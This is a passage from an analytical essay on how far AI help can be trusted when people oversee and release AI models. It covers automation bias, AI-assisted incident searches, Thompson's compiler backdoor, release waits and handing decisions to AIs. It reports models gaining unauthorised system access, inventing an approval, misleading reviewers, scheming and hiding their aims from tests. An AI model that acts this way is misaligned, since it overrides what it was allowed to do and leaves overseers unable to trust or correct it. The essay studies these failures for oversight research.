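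McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did something similar for computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They hired programmers to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and rewarded an AI critic for finding them. On naturally occurring bugs, readers preferred the critic's comments to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic found more bugs than the human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms, so in this case human involvement improved the results.

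People can also judge answers well when two AIs argue over them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about stories they had not read. Two models that could read the story argued for different answers, one right and one wrong. The people chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

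The largest improvement outside a laboratory was in medicine. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned more than 80,000 Swedish women to ordinary breast screening or to screening in which AI sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in ordinary screening, and did 44% less reading.

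So AI help can clearly improve human checking, and the programmers' mistake doesn't show that people are better off without it. But these results depended on someone being able to find out the right answer. The bug-hunters knew which bugs they had planted, the debate researchers had an answer key, and doctors could confirm a cancer with a biopsy. The researchers also learned from these checks that the help was working, which participants could not have known from their own experience.

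People do much worse when the AI is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 45% of the time when it was incorrect. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. The falls would have been much smaller if both groups had been able to tell when to ignore the suggestions.

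These results are compatible with the Swedish ones. Suppose reviewers working alone are right about 80% of transcripts. With AI help, they are right 90% of the time on the 95% of transcripts that the AI judges correctly, but only 45% of the time on the rest. Their overall accuracy rises to about 88%, but their chance of correcting the AI when it is wrong falls from 80% to 45%. A release team that measured only average accuracy would think its reviews had improved, even though its reviewers had become worse at catching the AI's mistakes, which is what they were there to do.

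Much also depends on what developers reward the AI for. The code critic was rewarded for exposing errors, but many models learn from people's approval of their answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how training on approval affected people who had only a few minutes to check each answer. The training made the model's answers more convincing but no more accurate. People accepted wrong answers more often than before, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and about 18 on programming problems. Reviewers who had grown more confident because the answers were more convincing would have been mistaken, and someone who knew about the training could have predicted this, as with the drug in the discussion of the reflection principle.

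### Checking Claude with Claude

Release teams at AI companies rarely have known correct answers to check their judgments against. Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4.6 system card that the model had helped debug its own tests, and warned that teams under time pressure might accept code changes they did not fully understand. Some of the company's evidence came from asking 16 employees whether they thought Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, an ability that would trigger further safety commitments. None thought it could with current or near-future supporting software, though some thought it might with sufficiently powerful software. On one test, an experimental set-up had already more than doubled the model's performance.

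METR's trial is a reason not to give such opinions much weight. But the programmers in that trial overestimated how much AI was helping them, and overestimating a model's abilities would usually make a release team more careful.

A failure of AI help in the summer of 2026 is more worrying, because nobody seems to have noticed it for weeks. On 30 July Anthropic described three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them with an AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

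Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per transcript, one person working full time would have needed about 77 years to do the same review, so people could not simply have done it themselves.

The new search found all four known incidents and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the size of the search suggests. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four, and one that caught 80% would have a 41% chance. The search's designers also knew about the four incidents beforehand, so finding them doesn't show that Claude is equally good at spotting other kinds of incident, though it may be.

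In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that experience with earlier models made severe hidden misalignment less likely in newer ones. It acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, which would make a good record less informative. The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

In METR's outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low. They agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's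 internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but did neither.

A year earlier, METR (2025) had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not make obvious, but considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited. That reason was sound at the time, but it weakens with every more capable successor, so overseers will have to depend more on the methods that METR doubts.

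Greater access to evidence did not remove all disagreement. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the investigators saw extensive private data. They agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are not yet any settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or just taught them to pass. Without settled methods, overseers cannot tell how accurate their judgments are, even when an outside expert agrees with them.

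### When AI decides which arguments people see

AI can also influence people's judgement by controlling which arguments reach them. Wei Dai raised this possibility in an online discussion with Christiano, who had described a future in which automated systems examine people's messages first and warn them about the intended effects.

Dai imagined an attacker who tells an AI to talk to someone, perhaps for years, until they adopt and spread a certain ideology or moral theory. The AI would make its messages look like an ordinary conversation about philosophy, so the attack would be hard for a filter to recognise. The filter might learn what each person would normally write and flag anything unusual. But suppose Ana sincerely changes her mind in a direction the filters did not predict. Her AI might warn her that if she tells Ben, his filter will rate her as more likely to be compromised and may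 block her. People's moral views would then develop according to what the filters predicted and let through. Mistakes in the filters could also become permanent, because people who wanted to fix them could not tell sincere colleagues from compromised ones.

Christiano replied that a filter should judge a message by its likely effects, not by whether the sender seems compromised. He thought recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. If an attacker's AI can predict that a message will push Ana towards a false conclusion, an equally capable AI working for her can predict the same thing and give her new opinion less weight. He also expected people to postpone the hardest moral questions until the dangerous period was over, and asked whether they would do so or keep arguing online.

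This is a thought experiment, so it can't establish how likely such filtering is. Christiano's answer seems sound when both sides have equally good AI and know the same things. But he recognised the difficulty that the filter receives only the message the attacker sends, not the ones the attacker rejected.

Suppose honest arguments are equally likely to push Ana towards a conclusion or away from it. An attacker who writes three arguments and sends the one that best supports the conclusion will push her towards it seven times out of eight. Ten messages in a row that push her towards it give the filter strong evidence of manipulation, because such a run is about 270 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest sender. But if the conclusion is true, perhaps 80% of honest arguments will support it. The same run is then only about 2.5 times as likely to come from an attacker with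 a weak case as from an honest friend with a good one. Telling them apart requires knowing how good the case is, which is what Ana was trying to find out.

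## Checks that do not depend on the newest model

Ana cannot tell a manipulator from an honest friend while everything she knows about the case comes from them. A fact from another source would help her more than a better way to filter what they tell her. A release team has the same problem with model 5, because each model helps shape the tests and summaries that people use to judge the next. The most direct remedy is to keep the newest model from influencing part of the checking.

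### A layer that no approval can change

Users of the theorem prover Milawa can replace its proof checker, but the code that makes the swap never changes. So no proof has to cover that code, which means Löb's theorem is not an obstacle.

Suppose a user replaces the original checker, V1, with V2, and V2 then approves V3. Trust in V3 depends on the proof that V2 accepted. But V2 accepts only what V1 could have proved, so if V1's theory is sound, what V2 accepted about V3 is true. The same holds for every later checker. None of the checkers proves that V1's theory is sound, and people decide to rely on it before they install anything.

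Milawa's new checkers can never prove more than the original, and a similar layer around an AI would have other drawbacks too. In *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, Fallenstein called the design "very problematic" for an AI that acts in the world. One reason is that the design assumes a clean boundary between the AI and the layer. A proof in Milawa cannot edit the installing code, but an AI agent on a company's network might edit the layer's files or persuade someone with access to do it. The layer would also tie the AI to a single architecture. A company that redesigned its models might have to rebuild the layer, and would then need some way to check the new layer.

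A simple version for a release team might be a machine that no model can access and that releases a model's weights only after two named people enter their keys. This would stop a model from inventing an approval, as Fable 5.1 once did. But the machine cannot check whether the two people judged well, so their judgement needs a separate safeguard.

### A compiler with a hidden trick

Programmers face a similar problem with compilers, the programs that translate the source code people write into the machine code computers run. Programmers usually compile each new version of a compiler with the previous one, much as a company uses model 4 to help build model 5.

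In the lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an attack in which someone changes a compiler so that it secretly adds a back door whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. The compiler also recognises its own source code, and adds both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker can then delete the changes from the source code. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, but every later version of the compiler will still contain both changes.

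David A. Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler that has nothing to do with the first:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler. The result is a new compiler. Its machine code will look different from the suspect's, because the unrelated compiler translates differently, but it should behave as the source code specifies.
2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source code again.
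3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler is clean, and compilation always gives the same output for the same input, the two binaries should match exactly, because in both cases a compiler that behaves as the source specifies has translated the same source. If the suspect carries Thompson's trick, the binaries will differ, because the unrelated compiler was not written to insert it.

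The unrelated compiler can be slow, and it can even contain a malicious trick of its own. A bug in it would most likely cause a mismatch, which is a false alarm rather than a missed attack. The method misses an attack only if both compilers carry the same trick, so the unrelated compiler must be independent of the suspect one but doesn't have to be perfect. A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source code, so someone still has to read the source.

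Part of this carries over to AI. A team can ask an unrelated grader to repeat model 4's work, and the grader can be useful even if it is worse than model 4. But a trained model has no source code that specifies what it should do, so the team has no exact result to compare it with. If two graders disagree on 60 of 1,000 transcripts, the disagreement doesn't show whether anyone tampered with a model, but the team can read those 60 first.

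The team could come closer to Wheeler's method by replacing whatever the suspect model produced. Say that model 4 wrote the safety tests for model 5, which passed 98% of them. People then write a new set from the same description, and model 5 passes only 85%. The new tests may just be harder, so the team can try both sets on a model from another company. If that model does equally well on both, the new tests are probably no harder, and model 4's tests may have been lenient in a way that suits model 5.

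### Older models and sealed tests

An older model is the easiest independent grader to find. Model 5 cannot have influenced model 3, because model 3 was finished long before it. A company can keep a frozen copy of model 3 to grade every later model. annawang mentions a stricter idea from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which would let only AIs trained at least nine months earlier help with AI research.

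A newer model cannot have influenced an older grader, but the older grader may have influenced the newer model. Model 3 may have written training data for model 4, and model 4 for model 5, so model 5 may have inherited a fault that began in model 3. An older grader is therefore better at catching recent faults than inherited ones. It also becomes less capable relative to the newest model with each generation. A grader from another company avoids the shared ancestry, but capable models from different companies also tend to make similar mistakes.

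A team can also write its tests and pass marks before it trains model 5, then seal them so that neither the new model nor a team in a hurry can adjust them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed something like this for capabilities. Under his proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on certain measurements and commit not to cross each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

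The main measurement would be pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before it learns to carry out tasks. Developers can calculate it without asking anyone to grade an answer, so a biased grader cannot distort it. But a model could have a low loss whatever its aims, and the measurement doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models have learned to exploit faulty practice tasks. A company can use a limit on loss to decide when to stop and look, but people still have to decide whether they have reached the monitoring milestone, and any error that AI help can introduce could affect that decision.

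Sealed tests also go out of date, because they cover only the dangers their writers thought of at the time. A team could add new tests for each new model while keeping some old ones unchanged, to check whether the new tests were consistently easier to pass.

### Reading without help

The newest model has very little influence on people who read transcripts without AI help, so they can serve as a check on it. However, they are slow, and a good AI grader may be more accurate. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes the best argument for no longer relying on them. The argument is that if a system reliably outperforms you, you are most likely to be right if you replace your own reasons with its verdict, and mixing in your own opinion only makes the result worse.

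Suppose model 4 judges 95% of transcripts correctly, Ana judges 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 23% of all transcripts, with model 4 right on 19% and Ana right on 4%, so Ana should not simply overrule the model.

Lange nevertheless rejects full deference and argues that people should treat an AI's output as one reason among others. Lange says they should not defer when the question lies outside the area where people have validated the AI, when the AI shows bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when they have evidence that the AI probably did not consider.

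The example shows why Ana's opinion is still useful. If colleagues study the 23% of transcripts on which she and model 4 disagree, they will see four-fifths of model 4's mistakes. This works only if Ana reaches her verdict before she sees the grade, and if she stays good at the job. Lange warns that people who always defer will lose their expertise, so a team has to keep having people judge transcripts unaided if it wants them to be able to do so next year.

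Ordinary transcripts may contain too few faults to show how often a grader misses one. If 2% of them contain a fault, a random sample of 200 will include only about four faulty transcripts, so the readers would need a much larger sample or some planted faults.

### People from outside the company

Outside reviewers may be less inclined than staff to approve a model, but they are independent only if they can find their own evidence. METR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment, for example, was based on the company's own internal report. Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) identifies this as the limitation of all such reports.

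A law like the one suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) would require AI companies to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. The evaluators would judge whether a company's safety practices were adequate and verify that those practices worked as described. Anthropic has begun to work with some embedded evaluators. Their access seems a real improvement, because an evaluator who can choose which logs to open no longer depends on the company's selection. But there may be hundreds of millions of logs, and an evaluator who uses Claude to search them will miss problems that Claude fails to recognize.

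Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases, and even training runs and internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports this on behalf of the AI Futures Project, but expects disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is still weak. Outsiders may therefore lack a good test even if they are free of the company's incentives.

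Companies can also bring in outsiders by letting everyone try a model first. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, argues that companies should use only publicly released models for their own research. Many people with no stake in the company would then have used model 5 before it helped build model 6. But the public would also be the first to suffer from faults the company had missed.

### What a 14-day wait can show

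In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In the November sequel, he announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He called this a first small step, and would like the law to require a longer wait, initially of 60 to 90 days, that a government agency could extend.

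The wait lets the team test a model before using it. If the team finds a fault in model 5 on the tenth day, model 5 will not yet have done any capabilities research that someone has to find and redo.

How much the team can learn in the time available depends on the fault. The table shows the chance that a randomly occurring fault will appear at least once while a single copy of the model runs continuously.

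| How often the fault appears | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a week on average | 86% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Once a month on average | 37% | 86% | 95% |
| Once a year on average | 4% | 15% | 22% |
| Only after 100 days of continuous work | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Running many copies helps detect rare random faults. A hundred copies would raise the 4% in the table to about 98%. But extra copies don't help with a fault that develops only as a model accumulates months of memories. annawang notes that more capable models are starting to have problems that short tests are unlikely to reveal, such as problems with memory, very long tasks or swarms of agents, and suggests that the wait should perhaps grow over time. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 90 days of good behaviour may be no better evidence than 14 days.

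The wait also doesn't make the tests independent of the new model. Anthropic's promise, as Amodei worded it, covers only research on capabilities, so the company could still let model 5 write its own safety tests or analyse the results. A fixed wait gives people time to run checks that the new model has not influenced, but they have to choose to run them. annawang's version is stricter in one respect because it would forbid all internal use except safety testing, but that exception might also let the new model take part in its own assessment.

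Critics have focused on how little time the wait would gain. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that Anthropic is six generations away from losing control of its models, and calculates that six 14-day waits would add only 84 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, in which a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and thinks they are also worth having as practice.

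Longer waits would allow better tests, but a company could lose its lead. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. In Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

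### When people can no longer check

All these checks assume that people can still understand enough of the work to judge it. Some safety researchers expect people to lose this ability. If AI agents complete 10,000 research tasks a day, each worth four hours of human work, reviewing one day's output at one minute per task would take 167 hours. Twenty-one people could do this in eight-hour shifts, but they could not understand four hours of research in a minute, so they could approve a safety result without noticing that the agents had faked it.

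On this view, such a company has already handed its safety work to AIs, whatever its rules say, and it would do better to plan the handover. The test is whether handing over would be safer than keeping people in charge, since human overseers also leak secrets, make mistakes and stop responding to alarms that sound too often. Handing over is safer if two conditions hold:

- **Capability.** The AIs are better than the people they replace at everything the work requires, including foreseeing dangers and noticing where they may be wrong.
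- **Trust.** The AIs are about as safe as they appear in tests, and will remain at least as safe as those people until the work is finished.

Developers can test capability fairly directly. They could use the AIs for several months and try hard to make them fail. They could also leave a year of safety research out of the training data and see whether the AIs rediscover the results.

Trust is harder to test, because all the evidence comes from situations that people could check. The main argument for trust is that an AI that behaves well on similar tasks, and is not deliberately hiding its aims, has no obvious reason to change when the real work begins. One objection is that a kind and honest musician might still do terrible damage if put in charge of a country's economy. So developers have to rule out deception, and the AI also needs good judgement about problems that nobody has tested it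 on.

The real work might also take the equivalent of years of human effort, far longer than any test. Supporters reply that the AIs could keep testing one another as the tasks grew, and could correct small errors before they became large. This depends on the AIs not all making the same error. If they are copies of one model, a bad argument that convinces one may convince them all, whereas a human colleague might object. Supporters therefore require that the AIs' failures be no more alike than a person's and an AI's would be, so the safety of the process still depends on independent checks after people have left it.

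### Asking an AI whether to trust it

One version of the plan is to ask the AI itself whether people should hand over to it. The AI might run experiments before answering, and if it were wiser than its developers, its advice could be better than anything they could work out alone.

A deceptive AI would also recommend the handover. Suppose a team is 70% confident that model 6 is trustworthy. A trustworthy model would recommend the handover 80% of the time and otherwise advise the team to wait, while a deceptive model would always recommend it. If model 6 recommends the handover, the team's confidence should fall from 70% to about 65%. As with the corrupted judge, a no would be much more useful, because only a trustworthy model would give one.

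The team could instead give the question to a different AI that it can still supervise, record everything the AI does, and read parts of the record to see whether it behaved like an honest researcher. For example, someone might ask whether the AI had considered a certain objection, and then read the passage where it did. The team should also choose some passages at random, because an AI that picks every passage they read controls their evidence, just as the manipulator controlled Ana's.

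Critics also argue that if people cannot tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones, an AI trained on the arguments they prefer will learn to produce arguments they like, whether or not they are good. Supporters answer that developers can train an AI to change its mind in response to new evidence as the most reasonable people do, and then give it far more time to think than people have. That is more promising than rewarding conclusions people like, but someone still has to recognise good reasoning, and people may be able to do that only on questions they understand.

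A related dispute is over what developers should do when a test catches a model scheming. If they train the model until it passes, it may just learn to hide its aims from the test. They could instead discard the model, change their methods and train another. Suppose half of all candidate models scheme, and the test catches 90% of the schemers and never fails an honest model. As long as each candidate has the same chance of scheming, the first one to pass has a 9% chance of being a schemer, however many the team rejected before it. If training against the test taught every schemer to pass, the chance would be 50%. Repeated rejections could still favour methods that happen to produce models that fool the test, although probably much more slowly than training against it would.

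### The hope that deference will improve

The hope that each set of AIs would make the next handover safer comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who calls it the "Basin of Good Deference". The AIs would have to be wise as well as corrigible, since they could be entirely willing to accept correction and still make a disastrous decision.

He is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works or how easily developers could reach it. Keeping AIs inside it, so that later deference goes well, also takes open-ended work that people cannot check effectively. Even the AIs might not know how much of their effort this work needs. He mostly assumes that developers have already ensured that the first AIs are not scheming, which he regards as a large part of the difficulty. Anthropic has similarly argued that its work would become much easier once the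 first models to run important alignment projects on their own were well aligned, but that models might instead sabotage safety measures or hide what they can do.

Safety work could also take too long. If each new generation takes 100 days of research and the work to keep the AIs trustworthy adds another 10%, a company with a 30-day lead over a rival that skips this work would use up its lead in three generations. If the work added 50%, the lead would not last one generation. Greenblatt thinks the extra effort could be negligible or many times that of the other research, though the AIs might gain time by helping to arrange agreements between rivals. If the first handover goes well, he gives the AIs a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as a month.

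He recommends deferring first to AIs only slightly more capable than the work requires. Less capable AIs are less likely to scheme and easier for people to oversee. People could also keep some tasks, such as strategic decisions, for a while and hand over the rest. He still regards a rushed handover as hugely risky and would much prefer more time.

### A veto without a judgement

*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft by the AI Futures Project, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People have handed over trust when an AI could seriously harm them and they rely on it not to. They have handed over decisions when the AI's choices determine what happens, even if a person keeps the formal right to decide and still signs the order.

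The draft compares the second situation to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is law, but the vizier's views are the better guide to whether the kingdom will go to war. In a scenario the group wrote, an AI negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and a human committee approves it. The committee has objected to the AI's plans before. Each time, the AI patiently explained why the objection was mistaken and the members came to agree, so although they can still veto its plans, they no longer have views of their own on which to base a veto.

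People can also hand over trust while still making the decisions. A programmer who lets an AI write most of a program, and could not detect a back door in it, has handed over trust even if she chooses every feature. The group expects leaders of AI projects to hand over trust too early, and then to hand over decisions too late, keeping people involved when they mostly get in the way.

One critic of the draft found the idea of handing over trust too vague to be useful. A company's employees could destroy it if they all agreed to, but nobody says the shareholders have handed over trust to them. The critic would rather ask how much oversight there is, how well designed the checks are, and whether power lies with one AI or with several competing ones. Those questions are easier to answer, and they fit the evidence about shared errors better than the idea of a single moment of handover does.

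Another commenter suggested that a handover can also be epistemic. A president who makes every decision personally, but bases each one on AI-written briefings, may in effect have handed over the decisions too. A release team is most likely to lose control of its judgement this way, because it can happen without anyone changing the rules or agreeing to it.

The team could measure how far reviewers defer to the AI by giving them 40 old cases they had not seen, whose outcomes people had established without AI help. Each case would come with an AI summary, and 20 of the summaries would support the wrong verdict. If the reviewers rejected most of those 20, they would still be using some of their own judgement when deciding whether to veto. If they approved 19 of them, the AI would be making the decisions.
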